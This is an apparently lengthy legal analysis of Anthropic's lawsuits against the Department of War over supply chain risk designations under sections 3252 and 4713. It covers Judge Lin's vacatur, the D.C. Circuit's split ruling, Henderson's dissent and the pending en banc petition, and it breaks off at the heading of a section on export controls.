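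Under the judgment, an American company might still qualify as an "adversary", for example if it secretly put malicious code in a weapons system it supplied. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that, at the time of the July hearing, the next year's defence bill would have barred the Pentagon from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms. If enacted, that rule would protect a company in Anthropic's position even if a higher court read "adversary" more broadly, though officials could still try to justify a designation on other grounds.

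### The steps the Pentagon skipped

The most obvious alternative to the designation was for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it do so. Hegseth repeated the statutory phrase about less intrusive measures in his determination, but the file contained no discussion of any. He also didn't discuss alternatives in the six identical notices he sent to congressional committees. Michael later stated in a court declaration that the Pentagon had considered alternatives, but he didn't say what they were. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that Hegseth had recited the required finding without doing the reasoning behind it.

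The government replied that ordinary purchasing powers would not remove the risk Anthropic posed as a subcontractor. The concern is real because the Pentagon could cancel its own agreement with Anthropic and still receive Claude inside another company's product. But Michael had not mentioned subcontracting as a reason for the designation. The ordinary debarment rules also limit subcontracts with excluded companies, and the Pentagon had not explained why those limits were inadequate, though a page of analysis might have been enough.

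Michael had also written the risk assessment, although the regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. He said that his office had taken over AI risk assessments after the Pentagon reorganised in 2025, and that it had the necessary expertise. The official responsible for research may well understand AI better than the official responsible for intelligence, but Michael did not say that the intelligence under secretary was unavailable or that the Pentagon had changed its regulations. He was also negotiating a contract with Anthropic when he wrote the assessment, which was the only analysis of whether the company was dangerous.

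The government argued that these errors were harmless, meaning they did not affect the outcome, because Hegseth was plainly committed to the designation. Lin rejected this argument because Hegseth had formed his view on incomplete information and might have changed his mind with a better assessment. Congress's failure to ask for more details did not show what it would have done if the Pentagon had properly informed it.

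A rule that excused errors because an official seemed unlikely to change his mind would help the officials who were least willing to listen. Hegseth, for example, seemed unlikely to reverse a decision he had publicly called final. Lin relied on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. She also thought the skipped steps were central to the statute and could have affected both the process and the result.

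### A file written after the decision

Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday. Michael finished his memorandum on Monday, and Hegseth signed the determination on Tuesday. The government's other supporting documents dated from those two days or from the lawsuit, except for a vendor's preliminary due diligence report from February 26. That report was written two days after Hegseth had threatened Anthropic, and it contained no evidence of the risks that supposedly led to the designation.

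The government pointed out that officials may have a preference before they study a question. It cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court allowed the Department of Homeland Security to end a border programme that its leaders had already wanted to end. Lin thought the comparison failed because the department had spent six weeks reconsidering a question it had already examined once. The Pentagon had produced its entire analysis of Anthropic in one business day, after years of working with the company without documenting any supply chain concerns.

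The government's reasons also changed during the lawsuit. In a March 17 declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, government lawyers called the threat "model poisoning" and said Anthropic's access to deployed models was not the Pentagon's true concern.

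The government had dropped its main reason for the designation, interference during operations, and now relied on a secondary one, the danger of harmful updates by the vendor. Dropping a mistaken argument is not dishonest in itself, and the government had not invented the concern about updates for the lawsuit, since the original memorandum had mentioned it. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered the change together with the hurried file and the skipped steps, and concluded that the stated reasons appeared pretextual and that the designation was arbitrary and capricious. Lin relied on the census case, in which the Supreme Court had also inferred pretext from an accumulation of unusual circumstances.

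Michael emailed Anthropic that a deal was "very close" the day after Hegseth signed the designation. The email was not in the administrative record, but Lin admitted it under the exception for bad faith, treating pretext as the standard example of bad faith. She had already found significant evidence of pretext in the record, and said that she would have reached the same conclusion without the email. This order matters because a company normally cannot search officials' correspondence for a bad motive until it has pointed to something suspicious in the record.

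Michael may have believed that a suitable contract would make the risk acceptable, but government lawyers later said that the company could secretly alter a model regardless of the contract's terms. If that was the real concern, signing a contract would not have resolved it.

Lin also considered a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, because the administrative record did not explain how the company delivered models or how the Pentagon tested them. The government objected that Anthropic should have sent this information to the Pentagon instead. Lin replied that the company had not known the basis for the designation until after it sued. The government had itself relied on part of the declaration and added two of Michael's later declarations to the record.

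### The hearing Anthropic did not get

The due process claim began with the stigma-plus test. The designation had labelled Anthropic a potential adversary, and the measures together took away its right to compete for federal work and to do business with defence contractors. The government disputed both points. It argued that Anthropic had suffered no real stigma, citing reports of the company's growing revenue in April and June, but by then the injunction had blocked the measures. It also argued that not every agency had obeyed the president before the injunction, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered what the orders required agencies to do, not how quickly they complied.

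Lin then weighed the three *Mathews* factors.

| Factor | Lin's assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's interest | Its reputation and its eligibility for federal work were both significant |
| Risk of error | High, because Michael's memorandum rested on a basic misunderstanding of Anthropic's access to its models, which the company could easily have corrected |
| Government's interest | National security is very important, but the government showed no urgency that prevented it from giving notice |

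Three days before the post, Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that he would designate the company if it rejected his terms. The government could reasonably call this a warning, but Anthropic learned from it only that the Pentagon disliked its contract position. Nobody told the company that officials believed it could disable Claude during an operation, so it had no chance to explain that it could not.

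On urgency, the government's concern had shifted to future models, and the Pentagon controlled whether to deploy them. It could have refused every new version while it waited for Anthropic's reply. It also planned to keep using the existing version for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency that left no time to send Anthropic a letter.

The government argued that the chance to seek reconsideration within 30 days or to sue was enough. It also relied on a part of section 3252 that lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses. Lin answered that an agency following a statute must still comply with the Constitution. The need for secrecy could not explain the lack of notice either, because the government had filed the entire administrative record on the court's public docket.

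The judge's ruling requires advance notice of a section 3252 designation when the target is a domestic company with substantial federal business and the government shows no urgency. The Pentagon may still act before giving notice in a real emergency, and some foreign targets have no due process rights.

### Refusal or criticism?

Anthropic's First Amendment claim raised the question of motive more directly. The company had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the measures. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures without those statements, not merely that it could have. Mixed motives are therefore riskier for the government under this rule than under the APA.

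The evidence that criticism mattered came from the officials' own words. Hegseth's post attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum listed the company's hostility in the press among the factors that increased the risk. The government's measures against Anthropic themselves contained the hostile language, which distinguished the case from a Ninth Circuit decision earlier in 2026 on a federal employees' union's challenge to an executive order. In that case the hostile remarks appeared in talking points accompanying the order, and the appeals court thought the president would have issued the order anyway.

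The government replied that Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without penalty, and that officials acted only when the company refused the contract term. It said they would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused silently. This argument is serious because Hegseth demanded a signature in his ultimatum and did not ask Anthropic to stop talking.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had used Claude under similar restrictions for two years and had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance. Nothing in the file suggested that the company was untrustworthy until the dispute became public. The government also argued that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Judge Lin thought the continued talks suggested the opposite, because officials were willing to make a deal in private after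 making a public example of the company.

The timing partly supports both accounts, because Anthropic's public refusal on February 26 was both criticism and a rejection of the contract term. The burden of proof therefore matters, because once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, a judge who was unsure whether the criticism or the rejection had caused the measures would have to rule against the government. At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

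### The other agencies and the president

Anthropic also sued the civilian agencies under section 558(b), the APA's bar on unauthorised sanctions and orders. The government called the agencies' actions "internal IT housekeeping" and argued that an agency does not punish anyone by switching from one optional AI model to another.

That defence was weak here because the agencies had said they were obeying the president, and most acted within hours. It would be a good defence for an agency that had compared several models and preferred a competitor's. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the agencies' instructions were orders with immediate consequences, because Anthropic lost each agency as a customer and could not seek its business in future. Since the president's directive violated the First and Fifth Amendments, orders that carried it out were not "authorized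 by law".

| Result under section 558(b) | Agencies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic won | War, Treasury, State, Homeland Security, Energy, General Services Administration, Office of Personnel Management, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Federal Housing Finance Agency | They issued final orders to stop using its products |
| Government won | Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, Securities and Exchange Commission, NASA | They took steps to comply, but the record did not show a finished decision |
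| Government won | Social Security Administration, Federal Reserve Board, National Endowment for the Arts, Executive Office of the President | Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence they took part |

The middle row shows a weakness in the finality rule. Veterans Affairs suspended Claude "until further guidance", which cut off access as effectively as a permanent order but did not count as final. This made little difference here because Anthropic won its constitutional claims against those five agencies anyway. But a company with only a section 558(b) claim would have no remedy while such a suspension lasted.

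Anthropic separately argued, without success, that the president had no authority to order every agency to stop using its technology. Lawyers call this an *ultra vires* claim, from the Latin for "beyond the powers". It relies on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman's seizure of the steel mills because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised it.

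Lin rejected the claim because Anthropic had not developed it. The company mentioned four procurement statutes in passing but did not bring a claim that the directive violated any of them. Under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), alleging that a president exceeded his authority under a statute is not by itself a constitutional claim. Anthropic also had to show that the president had clearly exceeded any background power the Constitution gave him, and its brief reference to Congress's control of spending did not show that.

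Despite this loss, Lin could still forbid the agencies to carry out the directive because it violated the First and Fifth Amendments. But in a future case, a president might quietly tell agencies to stop buying from a company, without insults or any mention of its opinions. The company would then find retaliation much harder to prove, and would need a stronger argument about presidential power than the one Anthropic made.

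### What the order cancels and permits

Lin declared the measures unlawful and vacated both the designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. She also vacated agency actions implementing the president's directive and permanently barred the government from enforcing the directives, according to the case summary for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

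The government had asked her to send the designation back to the Pentagon without cancelling it, as the D.C. Circuit had done for the Iranian groups and Hesai. She declined because those cases involved only procedural errors, whereas the Pentagon had also misread the statute. A better letter or a properly signed assessment would not make Anthropic's conduct fit the definition. The government also had not shown that cancelling the designation would endanger anyone.

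Government lawyers also argued that Lin could not both vacate the measures and issue an injunction. The Supreme Court has suggested that an injunction is unnecessary when vacatur fully solves the problem. Lin thought an injunction was needed in this case because vacatur under the APA would not apply to the president's directive or stop agencies from following it again. The injunction applied to the agencies, not the president, who was not a defendant.

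The judgment leaves the Pentagon with considerable freedom:

- **Buying:** it can choose another AI vendor and stop using Claude.
- **Existing contracts:** it can end its contractual relationships with Anthropic by lawful means.
- **Contract terms:** it can keep asking for "any lawful use" clauses, since Lin did not rule on that policy.
- **Debarment:** it can begin ordinary proceedings if it has a permitted ground and gives Anthropic the required notice.
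- **A new designation:** it can reconsider the matter, because Lin returned the designation to the department. Under her reading of section 3252 it would need evidence pointing to covert sabotage, and it would have to follow the steps it skipped.

The Pentagon cannot use these powers to carry out the cancelled directives or to retaliate against Anthropic's speech. This limit may be hard to enforce. An officer who removes Claude from a military network might be lawfully changing suppliers or unlawfully continuing the ban, and because the action looks the same either way, a court would have to examine the officer's reasons.

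### The appeal

The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit. In April it asked the court to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled on the section 4713 exclusion, and the Ninth Circuit agreed because that ruling might narrow the issues, as MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports. The government has 21 days after the D.C. Circuit case ends to tell the Ninth Circuit how it wants to proceed. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on September 25, but Anthropic asked for en banc review on October 13, and that case was still open in November.

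Lin refused to delay her August order by even seven days. The next day, NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reported that the government would probably fight the ruling. To overturn it, the government needs to appeal the final judgment, because the permanent injunction has replaced the temporary one. The October case summary for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists only the still-pending appeal from the March order.

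## The D.C. Circuit ruling: why the second designation was upheld

On September 25, 2026, four weeks after Judge Lin cancelled the section 3252 designation, the D.C. Circuit upheld the separate section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national security risk, and they rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute.

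The ruling kept Anthropic out of Pentagon technology contracts and subcontracts despite the company's victory in San Francisco. It also gave agencies a much broader definition of a supply chain risk than the one Lin had applied.

### What section 4713 allows

Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act in 2018 to help agencies keep dangerous information technology out of their systems. Under section 4713, an agency head may refuse to contract with a supplier and may stop other contractors from using that supplier in their work for the agency. Agency heads generally have this power, whereas section 3252 applies only to the Pentagon. Neither section covers a contractor's private business.

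The agency head must normally complete these steps before excluding a supplier:

- notify the supplier and give it an opportunity to respond
- make a written finding that national security requires the exclusion, as a way to lower supply chain risk
- determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available"
- specify which kinds of procurement action the agency may take

Section 3252 does not require notice to the supplier, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* pointed out soon after Hegseth's post. Section 4713 does, but an agency head may "temporarily delay" the notice after determining that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The agency must still notify the supplier and hear its response as soon as practicable after dealing with the emergency.

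Hegseth used this exception in March, so Anthropic's first formal notice told the company about an exclusion that was already in force.

Under 41 U.S.C. § 1327, part of the same law as section 4713, a supplier can challenge an exclusion only in the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of being notified. This saves time because the case skips the district court. It also means that no other appeals court can disagree with the D.C. Circuit about section 4713, so a mistaken ruling by three of its judges will stand unless the full court or the Supreme Court corrects it.

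### The refusal to suspend the exclusion

Anthropic filed its case on March 9 and two days later asked for a stay, which would have suspended the exclusion until the court ruled. On April 8 Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao refused the stay. They weighed the harm to each side, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, and did not decide who was likely to win. They thought refusing a stay would expose one company to a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", while granting one would involve judges in managing how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". The United States was then at war with Iran.

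The judges accepted that Anthropic would "likely suffer some irreparable harm" and had raised substantial challenges to the exclusion, the trade publication SupplyChainBrain reported. They therefore expedited the case and heard oral argument on May 19.

"Relatively contained" understates losses that Anthropic had put at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The judges may also have overestimated how much work it would take to manage a stay. Two weeks earlier, Lin had blocked the section 3252 designation while leaving the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, and a stay from the D.C. Circuit could have left it the same freedom. In practice, the stay would mainly have let other contractors keep Claude in products they supplied to the Pentagon. That would still have been a serious intrusion if the Pentagon was right about the danger, since it might not always have known where Claude was running.

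### Whether a supply chain risk needs a bad motive

The appeal depended mainly on how section 4713 defines a supply chain risk. Such a risk exists if "any person" might sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product at any stage from design to retirement. The person must do so in a way that would spy on, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product's function, use or operation, or the information on it.

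Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind, and that an American company openly refusing a contract term was neither. Katsas disagreed after consulting dictionaries. He took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case. Under those meanings, a developer meets the statutory definition, whatever its motives, if it controls how its model behaves and so prevents a customer from using it for certain tasks.

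Katsas accepted that Anthropic had acted with "noble intentions", but he wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a news site that covers AI disputes.

This reading has some support in the text. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which suggests that the others do not require malice. The reading also makes practical sense from a commander's point of view, because if a targeting system fails mid-mission, the soldiers are in the same danger whether its engineers acted out of conscience or took a bribe. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) similarly argues that Lin's judgment gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer is a senior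 fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, and wrote the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

The dictionary meanings cover too much. Every engineer skilfully arranges and controls a product, and most software licences decline to allow something. A vendor that sells an agency mapping software with a limit of 500 users controls how the software operates and declines to let the 501st person log in. On the majority's definitions, that appears to be a supply chain risk. The agency would still have to find that excluding the vendor was necessary and that nothing milder would work, but those two findings would be almost the only limits on its power.

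### Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the catch-all phrase "otherwise manipulate" took its meaning from the words around it. Sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions are both hostile acts, so a court should read "manipulate" the same way. CCIA quotes her as saying that the statute covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She found support in the legislative history, which she took to show that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors".

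She also found the majority's reading odd because the statute concerns a *risk* that somebody may interfere with a product. A contractor that openly promises to enforce a restriction is certain to "manipulate" the product in Katsas's sense, so the word "risk," which normally describes an uncertain danger, would cover the announced terms of a sale.

Bot Mutiny reports that Henderson worried any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. She did not think Congress had written the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked.

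Henderson's opinion dealt only with the statute, so it is no authority for Anthropic's constitutional claims, although an exclusion that the statute does not authorise would fail even without those claims. She does not routinely rule against the government on security. In the 2010 case about the People's Mojahedin, she took the government's side on whether secret evidence could support a designation.

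Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also relies on the legislative history, arguing that Congress described different threats from the one the majority found in a dictionary. Frazier concedes that this history cannot decide a case by itself, and many judges give it little weight when they think the text is clear.

Henderson's reading is the more persuasive account of what the law is for. An agency might need a special power to exclude a supplier because it cannot plan around a hidden restriction as it can around a known one, usually by choosing another product. Her reading still has to account for why Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 when it had written "an adversary" in the older statute. Congress may have wanted to cover criminals and resentful employees, who can sabotage a product without being adversaries of the United States. The broader phrase would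 then change who might do the harm, but not what kind of harm counts. The choice of "manipulate" is harder to reconcile with her reading.

### The two definitions side by side

Hegseth signed both determinations on the same day and for largely the same reasons. Much of the difference between the two rulings comes from a few words in the statutes.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
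| Conduct | Sabotaging, maliciously adding unwanted functions or otherwise *subverting* | Sabotaging, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data or otherwise *manipulating* |
| Result | Spying on, denying, disrupting or otherwise *degrading* the system | Spying on, denying, disrupting or otherwise *manipulating* the product or its information |
| Products covered | National security systems | Information technology more generally |
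| Notice the statute requires | None to the supplier beforehand | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless the matter is urgent |
| Milder measures | The Secretary must find that none is reasonably available | The agency head must find that none is reasonably available |
| Reviewing court | A district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Lin cancelled the designation | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion |

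Publicly refusing a contract term is not subversion in any ordinary sense, but training a model to decline certain tasks can count as manipulating it if "manipulate" just means to control skilfully. Bot Mutiny reports that Katsas therefore wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, but that her decision did not control a case under the broader law.

The definitions also changed what the Pentagon had to prove. Lin asked for evidence that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a military system, and found none. The D.C. Circuit needed only evidence that Anthropic might stop Claude from doing something the Pentagon wanted, and the company had openly said so for months.

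But the statutes' wording does not fully explain why the rulings differ. Both statutes require the same finding about milder measures, and the same First and Fifth Amendments apply in both courts, yet the courts disagreed about those measures, the lack of notice and the role of Anthropic's speech.

The table also suggests that Congress had struck a balance by giving the Pentagon a narrow power that it can use without hearing from the supplier, and agencies a wide power that they can normally use only after hearing from the supplier. Hegseth used the wide power against Anthropic without hearing from the company first. A future secretary who wants to exclude an American company now has an obvious reason to choose section 4713.

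### The danger in the next version

Anthropic's best factual argument was that it could not interfere with a model once the Pentagon had installed it. It told the court it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". Lin had found a similar point persuasive, because Michael's original fear was that the company might disable Claude during an operation.

Katsas reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of its model through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a better argument than the one about a kill switch, because the power to refuse updates is only a partial safeguard. The Pentagon can test a new version and refuse to install it, but if it keeps refusing, it will be fighting with an old model while its opponents use newer ones.

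The D.C. Circuit took much of its evidence from Anthropic's account of how it trains Claude. The company has trained the model not to help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a written constitution, which co-founder Jared Kaplan described as "a set of normative principles" that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. The court added that such restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users more than once.

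Those facts show that Anthropic can train a model to refuse work. They are weaker evidence about the two uses in dispute, because Anthropic had put its bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare in the contract and had no technical means of enforcing them. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the commercial model, not the Pentagon's. The court could find a risk in future versions only by accepting the Pentagon's prediction that Anthropic might train them to enforce a limit that had existed only in the contract.

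The court gave that prediction considerable weight. According to CCIA, it said that judges owe the Pentagon "more deference" on national security assessments. It also relied on the Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Michael wrote that the question had "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Press reports that Anthropic put in the record identified the contractor as the software company Palantir and the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

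Katsas considered the Pentagon's uncertainty enough to uphold the designation. He wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail (quoted in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, Defense News, 2026). Some deference to the Pentagon is reasonable, because a court has no good way to measure that danger and a mistake could kill people.

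However, the danger exists with every AI supplier. At oral argument, Katsas said that even without the rhetoric and the kill switch, the Pentagon would have an unpredictable model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". But Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) points out that AI models in general are opaque, and the government had conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than its competitors. All the large developers also train their models to refuse some requests.

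The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested the main issue was trust. She said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" and described Anthropic as increasingly hostile in negotiations. That argument distinguishes Anthropic from suppliers that had accepted the Pentagon's terms. But it also leads back to the contract dispute, because Anthropic had lost the government's trust mainly by refusing to sign and explaining why.

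### A clean break

Section 4713 requires the agency head to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The majority thought total exclusion was acceptable. It said Hegseth had opted for "making a clean break instead of courting the delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every possible use of Claude by every major contractor.

If the Pentagon really could not rely on Claude, this answer is sensible. Contractors build AI into design tools, logistics software and office systems, and sorting safe uses from dangerous ones would take a long time.

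But some milder measures would not have required such an inquiry. The Pentagon could have ordered contractors to keep Claude out of weapons, intelligence and command systems while allowing it in invoicing software. It could also have required contractors to disclose where they used it. Expense and delay are reasons to prefer a simple ban, but Congress asked whether the alternatives were *reasonably available*, a stricter test than whether a ban was more convenient.

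It is also unclear whether the "clean break" reasoning was the Pentagon's or the court's own. Lin had found that the March file only repeated the statutory phrase about less intrusive measures and discussed no alternatives. In the DJI case six weeks earlier, the D.C. Circuit had said that a court may uphold a decision only for the agency's own reasons. The Pentagon may have supplied its reasons later, when it refused to reconsider the exclusion in June. If it did not, the "clean break" passage is hard to reconcile with the DJI ruling.

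### How late notice became harmless

Anthropic argued that Hegseth had invoked the exception for urgent cases without a genuine emergency. The majority replied that any mistake had become harmless because the Pentagon and Anthropic had since completed the exchange the company said it was owed.

On March 19 the Pentagon sent Anthropic a supplemental notice with the supporting documents, including Michael's memorandum, and filed its opposition to the stay in court. Anthropic then sent the Pentagon a response. The judges heard oral argument on May 19. Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3, and Anthropic told the court the next day.

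By mid-June the company had filed a second petition, which the D.C. Circuit consolidated with the first. The court also ordered another round of briefs, although Henderson would not have ordered them.

Katsas wrote that Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" and so could no longer show that the lack of an earlier hearing had harmed it. The majority therefore relied on a refusal that Hegseth issued two weeks after the judges had heard the case.

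The due process claim failed for a related reason. The majority held that the need to move quickly allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic first and hear its objections afterwards. The Constitution permits this in an emergency, but the evidence of one was mixed. The country was at war and the armed forces were using Claude, so the software's reliability was an immediate concern. However, the Pentagon had been arguing with Anthropic about contract terms since the autumn, and it planned to keep using the model for up to six months. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic complains that Hegseth asserted an urgent interest "in a single conclusory sentence".

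### Whether the ruling fits with *Hesai*

Five weeks earlier, another D.C. Circuit panel had refused to excuse a similar failure in *Hesai*, the case of the Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed without warning. One panel cannot overrule another, so Katsas had to follow *Hesai* or distinguish it. The day after the *Hesai* decision, Anthropic sent the judges a letter attaching a new ruling, almost certainly that one, and the government answered a week later.

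The Hesai and Anthropic outcomes are compatible. The Pentagon had never considered a reply from Hesai to its new evidence, so the court sent the matter back to let the company respond. Anthropic had already received the memorandum, answered it and got a decision, so sending its case back would have made the Pentagon repeat the same process.

The statutes also differ. Section 4713 expressly allows late notice in urgent cases, while the law behind the Chinese military list has no such provision. If the emergency was real, Congress had allowed the government to designate Anthropic first and hear from it afterward.

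The reasoning is much harder to reconcile with *Hesai*, where Judge Garcia explained that a company argues differently to an official who has not yet decided, and that uncertainty about what an earlier reply might have achieved counts against an agency that gave the company no chance to make one. By the time Hegseth read Anthropic's reply, he had publicly called his decision final, ordered contractors to boycott the company and spent weeks defending the exclusion in court. Reversing it would have meant admitting a mistake in the middle of two lawsuits. His refusal in June is therefore poor evidence of what he would have done in February if someone had explained that Anthropic could not switch off an installed model.

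Katsas's position is not unreasonable, since a rule that late notice can never repair the damage would give agencies little reason to provide it. The majority could have met both concerns by asking whether the official had considered the response with an open mind, which he might have shown by changing some of his reasons or consulting someone not involved in the original decision.

As the law stands, an agency can exclude a supplier without warning, disclose its evidence after the supplier sues, read the supplier's reply and reject it. If the court rules after that rejection, the supplier's complaint about notice will probably fail. Anthropic lost less in practice than this suggests, because Hesai won and stayed on the list anyway. But a supplier in Hesai's position at least gets a judgment that the government broke the law, and a fresh decision.

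### Contract refusal or public criticism?

The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but found no causal link between that advocacy and the exclusion. The court said the Pentagon had acted because of the company's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential".

A month earlier, Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about the section 3252 designation, partly because she was also reviewing the president's directive and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Those measures went far beyond Pentagon purchasing, so they were harder to explain as the result of a contract dispute. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the section 4713 exclusion.

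The two courts also described the speech differently. Katsas wrote about Anthropic's support for "greater governmental regulation of AI technology". The government had tolerated that support for years, which is good evidence that it did not prompt the government's action. Lin focused on the company's public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations. Michael had listed the company's hostility in the press among his reasons for calling it a risk, so the evidence that speech prompted the action is much stronger if the relevant speech is the criticism.

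Anthropic's petition cites Hegseth's references to the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "defective altruism". The majority could fairly answer that an angry official may still have a sufficient reason for his decision. The Pentagon wanted a contract term, Anthropic refused it, and the Pentagon would have looked for another supplier even if Amodei had never given an interview. The refusal better explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude than why it also called Anthropic a national security risk.

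### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel to rehear the case or, failing that, the full court to rehear it (en banc review). En banc review requires the votes of a majority of the court's active judges. Under the ordinary appeal rules, the government files a response only if the court asks for one.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out the company's arguments:

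- **The statute:** the majority's reading gives the Secretary, and other agency heads, "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive.
- **The missing notice:** Hegseth skipped a step that Congress required, and the majority was wrong to call this harmless.
- **Due process:** earlier cases require notice before a security designation unless the government shows a particular need to act first. Anthropic says it got "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations".
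- **Speech:** the majority found no retaliation despite the Pentagon's own words, and in conflict with Lin's findings.

The comparison with terrorist groups is partly rhetorical, since the Iranian groups also got their hearing late and remained designated in the meantime. But it is accurate about the rule the court set for the State Department in 2001.

The conflict with *Hesai* is probably the best reason for a rehearing, because settling disagreements between panels is one of the full court's main jobs. Garcia, who wrote *Hesai*, is among the judges who can vote. Another good reason is that the statutory holding applies to technology suppliers across the government, and no other appeals court will get to consider the question. CCIA argues that the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a way of coercing contractors. CCIA has an interest in the outcome because its members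 sell technology to the government, but Henderson had raised much the same concern.

Before the ruling, fifteen groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic, including 149 former judges and a group of employees from its competitors OpenAI and Google.

There are also reasonable arguments against a rehearing. The D.C. Circuit rarely sits en banc. A judge who doubts the harmless-error passage may still think Anthropic eventually got a fair hearing, and prefer to wait for a case in which the supplier got none. The conflict with Lin's judgment carries little weight, because she is a district judge in another circuit and was applying a narrower statute. Judges may also hesitate to second-guess the Pentagon about software it uses in war.

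Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings favouring the executive. Three cases in eight years is a small sample, but they suggest that the full court is willing to disagree with a panel on executive power.

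The petition was still pending when Morse wrote, and the exclusion remains in force. Granting a rehearing would not lift it, because the judges refused a stay in April and Anthropic would need a new order to suspend it. The eventual remedy would depend on why Anthropic won. If the full court adopted Henderson's reading, the Pentagon would have had no power to exclude Anthropic for openly enforcing its contract terms, and the court would have good reason to cancel the exclusion. If the court corrected only the holding on notice, it could follow its approach in *Hesai* and send the matter back to the Pentagon, leaving Anthropic excluded in the meantime. If the full court refuses to hear the case, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to hear it.

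## Export controls and compelled supply: powers largely exempt from ordinary review

In both supply chain cases, judges could review whether the Pentagon had stayed within its statute and whether its reasons made sense. Congress has exempted export controls from most of that review. The Commerce Department used these controls against Anthropic on June 12, 2026, and the company switched off its two most advanced models the same day. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement that has since emerged a "de facto AI model licensing system".

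The Defense Production Act raises similar problems. The government has threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, but has not done so.

### The letter of June 12

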